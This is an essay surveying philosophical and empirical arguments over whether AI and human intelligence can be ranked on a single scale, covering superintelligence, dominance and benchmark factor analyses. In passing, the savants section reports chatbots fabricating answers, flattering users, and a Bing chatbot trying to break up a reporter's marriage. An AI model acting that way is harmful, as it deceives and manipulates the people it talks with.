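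These problems would shrink if a real general capacity lay behind performance on many different tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one does. They follow the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people come equipped for a number of specific mental operations. Picking out the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is unclear why this should belong to the same capacity as solving a word puzzle. Yet leaving vision out of intelligence would exclude a large part of what human brains do. IQ tests don't settle the question, because even if they track some wider set of abilities in people, they may not in anything else.

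Their main argument starts from almost the same definition as Legg and Hutter's. They propose that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and that it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But they refuse to sum performance across that range, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight them. People succeed in only a few. Our plans would mostly fail at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we can't sense electric fields in water. Faulting a language model for failing in a desert with no power supply would be as unfair as faulting people for echolocating poorly.

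Leike and Hutter's theorem is an extreme version of this point. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. If all plausible weightings put one system above another, it seems fair to call it more intelligent. Their argument therefore replaces the line with a partial ranking, in which only some pairs of systems can be ordered. How many pairs go unranked depends on how much the systems' patterns of ability differ. This part of their paper supports a difference in "kind" in the sense of a different pattern of ability.

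### Savants and strange mistakes

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) uses the term "savant systems" for systems that far exceed people in some respects and have serious deficits in others. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds and draw on much of what is on the internet to answer a question. But chatbots also make up answers and tend to agree with what the user already thinks. In 2023, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a reporter's marriage.

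Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose performance on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. A savant system would have to lose some of its abilities to qualify, and developers have no reason to remove them. She concludes that AI could reach superintelligence without ever being humanlike, and that people who wait for a humanlike machine to warn them may miss what is already happening. Her argument is about the pattern of abilities and, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, is compatible with a single scale of intelligence, because a machine could equal a person overall with a quite different mix of strengths. Similarly, hikers on different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this comparison, except that they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit.

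They also expect savants to be more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us at nearly everything. They argue that as long as machines are built differently from us, we will probably stay ahead at something. That doesn't obviously follow, because a different design explains why the strengths differ but doesn't guarantee people a lead in anything in particular. A calculator's circuits are nothing like a brain, yet it is faster than us in every branch of arithmetic.

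"Savant" has an unhappy history as a label for autistic people, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to speak of familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it thinks like us. The term takes people as its reference point but doesn't imply a ranking. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and a student's dormmates are more familiar than someone who can name the weekday of any date in the past century. Since a system can be familiar in what it does but strange in how it does it, this part of the paper also supports the idea of a difference in mechanism.

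Some evidence that machine intelligence differs in kind comes from altered images that fool image-recognition programs. Critics have treated these images as proof that the programs understand nothing. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared a program of this type to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered photographs so that a program would misread them, relabelled each one with the program's wrong answer, and trained a new program on the result. A person looking at the training set would see dogs labelled as cats, yet the new program did far better than chance on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. The faint patterns that misled the first program therefore do help to tell cats from dogs, although people can't see them.

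A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may therefore be responding consistently to something real. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre error doesn't prove a lack of intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a very high IQ score doesn't prove broad ability. That seems right, but it leaves only performance on a wide sample of tasks as evidence, and whoever picks the sample is again deciding how much weight each kind of task gets. People who depend on the program also have reason to worry about such errors, however intelligent it is.

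### The desert ant

Oldenburg and colleagues describe a position, Intelligence Pluralism, on which machines that reach the same answers as humans by very different means may not be solving the same problems. It is the opposite of the realism that they find behind single-scale measures. Pluralists hold that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, and that each process makes sense only in the setting where it developed. They conclude that comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless.

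The pluralists' first example is the desert ant, which lives on ground without landmarks. It finds its way home by path integration, using the distances and directions it has walked. If it goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the nest is 50 metres away, about 37° west of south, and the ant can head straight for it. In a forest the straight line would run into trees, and an animal that steers by landmarks would do better. Each method is best where it evolved, so pluralists see no universal best method that both animals approximate.

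Realists reply that both animals solve the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, in two ways. Pluralists answer that we impose the description "route planning" on the ant. Oldenburg and colleagues write that ants follow chemical gradients. That would fit an ant following a scent trail, but it isn't path integration. Path integration is a rather good example for the realist, because sailors did the same calculation, known as dead reckoning, with a compass and a log for centuries.

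The ant doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's formula either. It would earn rewards in deserts and few in forests, while an animal that could switch methods would earn them in both. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that realists can allow different systems to be optimal under different constraints. The ant does show a difference in mechanism, but to conclude that no comparison is possible, pluralists need the stronger premise that a problem exists only for one type of agent in one type of environment. Oldenburg and colleagues conclude from this premise that a fair comparison would have to hold the exact pairing of agent and environment fixed, and would then compare the system with itself. But that reasoning would also rule out comparing two people, who differ in their bodies and histories, and we can still say that one of them is the better navigator.

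They also raise an objection to pluralism themselves. If every strategy that works in its setting counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word explains nothing because it applies to all of them. (Kelly comes close to this when he concludes from the fact that cockroaches are as highly evolved as people that there is no ladder of intelligence.) They respond by asking about other properties, such as how efficient an agent is in its setting, how dangerous it is to other agents, or how innovative it is compared with them. These properties are relational, meaning they hold only among a particular set of species.

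That gives pluralists something useful to study, but calling one agent more innovative than another compares systems, which pluralists had said was meaningless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition serves them better. It counts only the use of information to reach goals, and it treats breadth as a matter of degree. A fern then has little or no intelligence and a squirrel has a fair amount, but nobody has to decide whether a squirrel has more than an octopus. Pluralists can accept this definition and still hold that many comparisons have no answer. The objection therefore defeats only the stronger claim that systems can't be compared at all.

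### Whether language models are minds at all

A more radical claim is that large AI models are the wrong kind of thing to compare with a human mind. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that the models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as means by which people use information that others have gathered. On this view, the models are not individual minds, or even early versions of them.

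Farrell and colleagues compare language models to market prices. A baker doesn't need to know about a drought on another continent, because the price of flour already reflects it. The price is convenient because it leaves out nearly all the detail. On this view, a language model similarly summarizes a huge amount of text, but users can also ask it to rework the material, turning ornate prose into plain prose or the reverse. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. We imagine a single person behind the words because people have always used invented characters to pass on information. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, puts it more bluntly on his website, where he signs as CRS (2025)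 and calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

In their account, people and other animals are agents because they act in a changing world, build and revise their own models of it, and come up with new goals. They argue that large models do none of this and that making them larger won't change that, though another kind of artificial system might do these things one day, since brains do. This is a strong claim of a difference in kind, but it differs from Klainerman's, which sets human minds apart from everything else. They hold that today's models are not minds at all, so it makes no more sense to ask whether a model is smarter than a person than to ask whether a library is smarter than its readers.

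Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, also speak of a category error, but they start from human intelligence, which they argue is embodied and collective. It depends on shared language, methods and institutions, they say, so testing a machine against one person in an exam leaves most of it out. They add that the training text comes from a narrow slice of humanity, with about 80% of online content in just ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Their objection to comparisons with lone individuals is fair, but testers can partly meet it by comparing models with groups. In the August 2026 results, the best models beat committees of experts on science questions, though a committee is far smaller than a civilisation. Their point about bodies is harder to meet with a test and, like Klainerman's, supports the view that human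 and machine intelligence differ in kind.

Farrell and Shalizi restated the technology view in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They trace the current debate to Vinge's 1993 essay and suggest that the real Singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution. They also argue that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare cases, so such models should be weakest with anything truly new. A month earlier, in *Complementary Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Julian Togelius had made the related observation that language models know about everything from peat bogs to Paul Krugman, yet few if any truly novel insights were attributable to them. The mathematical results of autumn 2026, many of which even Klainerman accepts, count against both claims, because the proof of an open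 problem does not yet exist in any library for a model to retrieve.

Tools and agents have also become harder to tell apart. A model that works for hours on a piece of software can run its code and try another approach when it fails, which is at least part of what Farrell and colleagues reserved for agents. It still doesn't carry lessons from one job to the next the way a person does. Togelius compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes. If machines can acquire the traits of an agent one at a time, the difference looks more like a difference in abilities than in category.

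Even if the category is right, it doesn't limit what the models can do. Bureaucracies, which are on the list of social technologies, routinely carry out plans that no single official could. Farrell and colleagues don't claim that the category implies a limit. They think seeing models as cultural technologies should raise our estimate of their possible effects, given what print and markets did.

### Intelligence with a direction

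Togelius writes that machines have already overtaken people more than once, and that they never will. He draws this from the history of AI, in which researchers repeatedly chose a task that people were good at and got a machine to do it in an unhuman way. Chess programs examine huge numbers of positions, while people look at a few lines of play and judge the positions better. Medical experts struggled to state what they knew as rules, and the program MYCIN, which took years and about 500 rules to build, never entered clinical practice. DeepMind's programs needed the equivalent of 38 days of play to learn each Atari game, which a person usually learns in less than an hour, and changing the colors on the screen left them unable to play. These cases are evidence that the machines work by different mechanisms than people do.

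To describe patterns of ability, Togelius then pictures each type of intelligence as a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length. Symbolic planning, language models and people each point in a different direction, and lengthening one arrow may add little progress in the direction of another. He says no machine will surpass human intelligence as such, because none will ever point in exactly the same direction as ours.

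But a machine whose abilities point in a different direction from a person's can still be ahead on every one of them. Suppose there are only two abilities, and a person scores 3 and 4 on them while a machine scores 10 and 5. The arrows are about 27° apart, and the machine is ahead on both abilities. The angle also depends on the units. If the second ability is measured in units a tenth the size, the scores become 3 and 40 for the person and 10 and 50 for the machine, and the angle falls to about 7° although neither has changed. Lengths and angles make sense only if different abilities share a unit, which critics of the single scale deny. The machine is ahead on both abilities whatever units are used.

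Togelius would like researchers to stop imitating people and build what he calls complementary intelligence, which does things that we can't or don't want to do. His examples include high-frequency trading and interpreting reflected Wi-Fi signals. He also gives a moral reason, which is that people want to matter and so don't really want machines that can do everything we can, and do it better. That worry doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, but it does assume that a machine could surpass us in everything.

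## The view that machines can surpass humans without a single scale

Some people who expect superintelligence don't rely on a single scale of intelligence, and Yudkowsky is now one of them. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a question-and-answer page for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No". (A scalar is a quantity that one number captures.) They agree with critics that more computing hardware won't always make an AI smarter, that a smarter AI won't always be more powerful, and that progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason why a plateau should lie near the human range, since biological brains have limits that AI doesn't share.

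Their main argument is that animal intelligence can't be measured on a single scale either, yet there is a "clear and qualitative gap" between people and chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between machines and people, with machines ahead. This argument is more careful than the one that places a mouse and Einstein on a line, because it doesn't depend on distances between points on a scale.

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter post from July 2025, makes a similar case using a parody paper. The parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, argues that no machine could ever be larger than a person, because "largeness" might mean height, weight or volume, and any machine will surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others. This is absurd because a cargo ship is larger than a person on all of them. But a fishing rod is longer than most people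 and much lighter, so nobody can say which is larger without choosing a measure. The parody therefore answers the critics' objection only where the measures agree, and we need a way to tell when they do.

### Dominance

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Write A's scores as $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$ and B's as $b_1, b_2, \dots, b_n$, and let $w_1, \dots, w_n$ be the weights that somebody gives to the abilities. Then

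$$\sum_i w_i a_i \ge \sum_i w_i b_i \ \text{ for all weights } w_i \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a_i \ge b_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

A's total is at least as high as B's under every possible weighting exactly when A is at least as good as B on each ability. If A is at least as good on each ability, every term $w_i(a_i - b_i)$ is zero or more, so the sum is too. If A is worse on even one ability, B has the higher total when all the weight is on that ability.

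Suppose a person scores 7, 6 and 5 on three abilities. A first machine scores 9, 8 and 3, and a later one scores 10, 9 and 6.

| Weights on the three abilities | Person (7, 6, 5) | First machine (9, 8, 3) | Later machine (10, 9, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 6.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 5.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| All on the third | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The first machine beats the person if the third ability has less than half the total weight, and loses if it has more. Neither dominates the other, so we can't say which is more intelligent until someone justifies a set of weights. The later machine dominates the person, so the choice of weights doesn't affect their order.

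Dominance also requires only an ordinal scale for each ability, because all that matters is who did better, and different abilities need no common unit. The scores don't have to be added up either. Any formula that never lowers a system's total for getting better at something will rank the dominating system at least as high as whatever it dominates. This includes the formula that Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagined, which heavily penalizes incompetence.

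The list of abilities still matters, because adding to it can destroy dominance but never create it. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If the list includes finding one's way home by smell, some people won't dominate dogs for a long time. So to use "every way that matters" as a standard, someone has to decide what matters. This requires less than choosing weights, since each ability is either in or out, but a critic can still dispute the choice.

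Bostrom's superintelligence doesn't need full dominance anyway, because his definition asks for a large lead in "virtually all" domains. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates the definition with a hypothetical system that is ahead of people in 17 domains out of 20. Strictly speaking, nobody can rank that system against a person. In practice the ranking may take very strange weights to overturn. Give a machine ten times the person's score on the first two abilities and slightly less on the third, so that it has 70, 60 and 4.9. The person then has the higher total only if the third ability gets nearly all the weight, and more than 99.8% of it if the rest goes to the second ability. (Unlike dominance, that percentage does depend on the units.)

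According to the newsletter post, people do not dominate chimpanzees. A commenter in a forum exchange about intelligence graphs gives the example of a chimp, which would probably be better than an athletic man at choosing a route through the trees and judging which branches to avoid, a cognitive task as well as a physical one. The gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is real, but it isn't dominance. People irrigate deserts, wipe out diseases and have driven a car on the moon, and chimps survive because people let them, however good they are in the trees. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a lead in some abilities can settle the outcome even if the other side leads in others, which is a stronger and vaguer claim than the theorem supports.

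### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom's simplest example is a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. In passages that Chen (2023) quotes in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that at ten thousand times human speed, the simulated brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since a millionth of a thousand years is just under nine hours.

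A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. It does best on problems that can be split into parts that its members can solve in parallel and check separately. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling, new paradigms and recursive improvement.

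A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that such a mind can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. Bostrom illustrates the difference by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular cognitive ability with people who lack it.

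Speed is a difference in quantity, and it is the only form with a ratio scale, so "a million times faster" makes sense without any theory of intelligence. The collective form is mostly a difference in quantity too. The guide suggests that a single mind of comparable speed could do anything a collective can at least as well, because it could take on the members' tasks one after another. But a collective can't always match a fast mind. If someone needs a fact from the internet, a searcher who works ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary searchers might find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups benefit from members with different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind might vary its approach as well.

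Adding minds may also help less than one would expect from their number. One member of the reading group had counted significant advances in four published lists, and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He attributed the fall to how science is organised, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what other scientists produce. Another member, who worked on graphene, thought the problems had become harder. The first graphene experiments were simple and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable result might take a flawless stack of graphene and boron nitride with the material underneath it removed. Which explanation is right matters for machines. Copies of one program that share memories, an advantage Bostrom expects digital minds to have, could keep up with each other's work more easily, but they would still face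 the harder problems.

Only quality superintelligence is a new kind of thing. The chimpanzee argument depends on it, because a million fast chimps would not get to the moon. Quality superintelligence corresponds to Vinge's "strong superhumanity" and is the hardest form to measure. According to the reading guide, it isn't obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by any factor.

Bostrom makes the distinction less sharp by arguing that each of the three forms could eventually build the other two. They are good at different tasks, so they differ in "direct reach", but their "indirect reach" is the same. A fast humanlike mind with millennia to work could figure out how to design a better kind of mind, but Vinge's fast dog couldn't, however long it had. If that is right, there is a threshold above dogs past which more speed and time are enough to get there. The physicist David Deutsch also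 thinks there is such a threshold, and he thinks that people have already crossed it and that there is no higher one.

### Deutsch's case that people are already universal

Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, starts from the fact that a programmable computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, while a pocket calculator can do only the sums its makers built in. A bigger programmable computer is faster and has more memory, but it can't compute anything that a smaller one couldn't. Once a machine is universal in this sense, no further step like the one from calculator to computer is possible.

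Deutsch argued in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*David Deutsch*) that brains are universal too. The only limits on our hardware are therefore speed and memory, and we can extend both with whatever technology the machines use. Even if the brain had a special part for love or mathematical insight, an artificial part that computed the same signals could replace it. So a true AGI and a human being would have the same range. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch argues that the same universality means AGI must be possible.

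The argument is harder to make for software. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's answer from *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if Rees means we lack speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means something that no such aid could fix, he is saying that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch compares to an appeal to the supernatural. Deutsch holds that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that has an explanation.

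This conflicts directly with Yudkowsky and Soares. Deutsch holds that the gap between chimpanzees and people is huge, but that it opened in a single jump to universality, and that such a jump happens only once. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind with intricate enough changes to its neurons, although making them would be highly immoral.

The second half of the answer to Rees is weak as it stands. Rees can accept that those aspects of reality have an explanation and say that some other mind could grasp it, even if ours can't. To rule this out, Deutsch must assume that humans can grasp any explanation that any other mind can, which is the point in dispute.

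Readers of the forum post questioned whether computing something means understanding it. One said that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably work out A(5,5), a value of the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function, without understanding the result in any useful sense. A defender replied that Deutsch separates the two, since he speaks of universal explainers as well as universal computers. That is a fair reading of Deutsch, but the first reader pointed out that if explaining is more than computing, the mathematics of universal computers no longer shows that people can explain everything. We could hardly discover an exception ourselves, because it would be something we can't think of.

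Another reader objected that a universal computer needs infinite memory, which people don't have, so a limit on the quantity of memory also limits which theories we can hold in mind. The defender answered that we can always make more memory, which leaves open whether the added memory is part of the person. A third reader imagined himself in kindergarten, when he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic and then carried out every step of a calculation in semiconductor physics with no idea what any of it was for. He suggested that if someone slowly added better hardware to his brain today, his future self might come to understand anything, but couldn't necessarily explain it to his present self. On this view, Deutsch could be right about people with extended brains and Rees right about everyone else. Kurzweil makes the same distinction with the word "unenhanced".

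*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) rejects the premise and argues that human intelligence is not fully general. It concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because an AGI could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. But this conclusion follows from a definition of AGI that includes abilities people lack, and it does little to show whether anyone can build such a system.

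Patel's objections concerned differences between people. About a fifth to a quarter of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and may be unable to total a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that unless they have brain damage, their hardware doesn't prevent it. He said they lack the right ideas and a culture in which to acquire them, just as an adult who will never learn Mandarin lacks the motive and not the capacity. Patel thought this was a strained explanation of why identical twins who grow up apart have such similar IQs. He also suggested that a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle seems to have formed a theory and tested it, and that if cats' creativity has limits, perhaps people's does too. Deutsch attributed the cat's success to very sophisticated programs in its genes,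 and said that real creativity means things like telling a story.

Whoever is right about the twins, Deutsch's position allows for enormous differences in practice. In his view, someone who can't add up a deposit slip and someone who founds a field of physics are equally universal. A machine could be as far ahead of the physicist as the physicist is of the first person, or a million times faster, and still be the same kind of thing as both. If his argument works, it rules out quality superintelligence as a permanent gap in kind, but it doesn't rule out machines dominating people unless people get the same upgrades as quickly as the machines.

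According to Siskin's summary of a talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that AGIs would be people. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, which draws on Deutsch, says that language models only remix what is in their training data. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make that hard to maintain, although proving a stated conjecture is not the same as finding a problem worth solving. Deutsch emphasizes the choice of problem. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the exchange behind that article to 24 September 2025, when Altman suggested that a future model might solve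 quantum gravity. Deutsch accepted that a model would convince him if it did so and could explain how and why it had. His doubt about machines is therefore open to evidence, even if his claim about universality is hard to test.

Whether people can follow what superhuman systems do might provide some evidence on that claim. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, sets out two possibilities. Superhuman work may remain understandable, as in chess, where a player can watch the program AlphaZero's games and mostly see the point of the moves. Or intelligence may scale until its products are impossible for us to understand. He was unsure whether AlphaGo's famous move 37 was beyond human terms or just a style of Go that people can learn. Deutsch's view implies that people can learn it.

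### Whether one line can still describe the trend

*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a forum post from 2025, argues that if intelligence isn't a scalar, it isn't reasonable to draw it as one. The writer had asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. The same model wrote computer code, knew dozens of languages and could probably have beaten him at guessing where a photograph was taken, yet it took hundreds of hours to get through a Pokémon game. He couldn't imagine any upbringing that would produce a person with that mix of abilities, and concluded that people and AI don't fit on one scale, at least not a one-dimensional one.

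His examples were soon out of date. A commenter gave the 269-word task to another model, OpenAI's o3, which got it right. Another commenter explained that language models process text in chunks called tokens, so counting words is about as natural for them as it would be for a person to keep talking until they had said 269 words beginning with T. The writer replied that his point didn't depend on any one task. He said the line between what models could and couldn't do was much sharper than he had expected, and that they were as good as experts at one thing and useless at something closely related.

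Then a commenter asked whether he doubted that AI would soon surpass people broadly, or only that a single line was a good way to show it. He said he doubted only the line, so the two sides could still agree about the future. The best defence of the graph came from someone who accepted that abilities were uneven, but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, which would make the line roughly right for the graph's purposes.

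That defence works while people dominate the machines, and again once the machines dominate people, because every weighting then gives the same order. In between, as with the machine that scored 9, 8 and 3, the order depends on the weighting chosen by whoever drew the line. How much this matters depends on how long the middle period lasts. Strictly, it has already lasted for decades, since computers overtook people at arithmetic in the middle of the twentieth century. It is short only if we ignore a few exceptions at the start and at the end. The graph therefore needs the words "almost everything", just as Bostrom's definition needs "virtually all".

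### The remaining human advantages

People who expect machines to surpass humans, even without a single scale of intelligence, therefore have to show, for each thing humans still do better, either that machines will catch up or that the advantage won't matter. Neither claim follows from the mathematics of dominance, and measuring how far the gaps have closed requires test results.

There are serious arguments that some gaps will stay open. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, whose comments appear in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, expects that even very skilled AI systems will still do some things that look very stupid to us and really are bad for the systems themselves. Clever people have such blind spots too. The sociologist of science Harry Collins wrote *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* in September 2026, days after OpenAI announced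 that a model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics. He accepted that machines can make discoveries beyond human endurance and calculating power, but he thinks they do so in "closed" spaces, with clean data or fixed rules. At the frontier of science, he argues, a community has to invent new language for problems that nobody foresaw, and a machine outside that community can't take part. This argument depends as much on machines' present position outside the community as on what they are, so it would lose some of its force if they came to work with scientists day to day.

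Whether a remaining advantage matters depends on how abilities combine. In a weighted total, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, but some projects go only as well as their worst part. On such a project, the person who scored 7, 6 and 5 manages a 5, and the machine that scored 9, 8 and 3 manages a 3. A machine might get round this by avoiding the tasks it is bad at, as people turn on a light instead of learning to see in the dark, or by getting a person to do them. Easwaran expects capable systems to learn such methods, but he also thinks that a system attempting something really big will be held up by things it does very badly. He doesn't rule out a danger to human survival from AI, but he thinks it will probably look weirder than in most accounts, where the machine smoothly solves every problem it meets.

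## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

If an AI system's abilities tend to rise together, its weak points will probably improve along with its strong ones, and one number can describe its progress fairly well. Otherwise, developers will have to work separately on each ability that still falls short of human level. Psychologists have argued over a similar question about human abilities for more than a century. Researchers now apply their methods to AI, with benchmarks in place of mental tests and models in place of test-takers.

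### Spearman's general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman (*"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, 1904) reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed a single general ability, g, to explain this. Later researchers found the same pattern across many populations and sets of tests.

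A correlation of 0 between two tests means that one score is no guide to the other, and a correlation of 1 means that either score gives the other exactly. To summarise many correlations at once, statisticians often use a principal component. They rescale every test so that its scores have the same spread, then look for the weighted sum of the scores that separates the test-takers most widely. This sum is the first principal component. Its share of the total variance (a measure of spread) shows how much of the difference between test-takers one number can capture. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the share is

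$$r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

so ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give 55%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60% as the typical share in people. The formula is also a warning against comparing shares from different studies directly. With the same correlation of 0.5, two tests give 75% and fifty tests give 51%.

### Thomson's rival explanation

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that tests can correlate without any general ability behind them. Suppose that mental work draws on 1,000 small, independent elements, so that having one of them makes a person no more likely to have another. One test uses 500 elements picked at random, and a different test uses its own random 500. About 250 elements will be in both, which is half of what each test uses, and the scores will correlate at about 0.5. More generally, if each test draws at random on a fraction p of N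 equally variable elements, two tests share about p²N elements and each uses pN, so the correlation is

$$\frac{p^2N}{pN} = p$$

If ten tests each used half of the elements, the first component would account for about 55% of the variance. This is well within the range for people, although nothing in the model corresponds to a general ability.

Defenders of g argue that it isn't an accident of the tests, because independently built sets of tests give versions of g that correlate above 0.95. They add that g predicts education, job performance and health. But Thomson's model can produce the same agreement. Suppose there are two sets of K tests, and each test draws on a random half of the same elements. The totals for the two sets then correlate at about K/(K + 1), which is 0.95 for twenty tests. Both totals closely track the number of elements a person has, and that number would predict success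 in any job that draws on the same elements.

So the correlations can't show whether Spearman or Thomson was right. If Spearman was, raising someone's general ability would raise every score, whereas on Thomson's account, teaching them a few elements would raise scores only on the tests that use those elements.

### One large dimension among AI models

AI models show the pattern too, often more strongly than people do. In a 2024 study in the journal *Intelligence*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests. The scores correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call this factor "achievement" because the results looked like acquired knowledge and gave little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

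Epoch AI found much the same with newer models. It compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common, and the median correlation was again 0.73. One might expect a mathematics benchmark to agree with other mathematics benchmarks and much less with a coding benchmark. The difference turned out to be small, with a median of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. (Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair, so the individual correlations are rough.)

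In late 2025, Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind its Capabilities Index. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the most heavily weighted benchmarks, they ranged from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model therefore gets a high score on this component by doing well on nearly all the benchmarks. Half is less than the share in the other studies, but a larger set of benchmarks tends to give a smaller share, and Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the data with estimates from similar models.

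A second, much weaker component barely stood out from what random data would produce. It had positive weights on benchmarks where a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on benchmarks of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The analyst named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

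More recently, Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. It had scores on all twelve benchmarks that Zhu used for 96 combinations of a model and an effort setting. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance. In a standard check, it was the only component larger than random data of the same size would produce.

A single number still lost some information. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks modelled on paid professional work, a plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variance, while a three-factor description accounted for 81%. The gain was small, and the average did better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, though these methods predicted less well overall.

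The number of dimensions researchers find depends partly on their rule for counting them. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) scored 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight separate skills, using a more permissive rule than Zhu's. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions. The best description combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor alone was only somewhat worse at predicting answers the researchers had held back. So the extra dimensions are probably real, but they are small compared with the general factor that all the studies find.

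### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats that one dimension as if it were the only one. It now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have taken only some of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method was meant to compare models that had taken mostly easy tests with models that had taken mostly hard ones.

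Examination boards have the same problem when students sit different papers, and Epoch AI borrows their solution, item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model m should get on a benchmark b:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which determines how fast scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by looking for the values that together best reproduce all the known scores.

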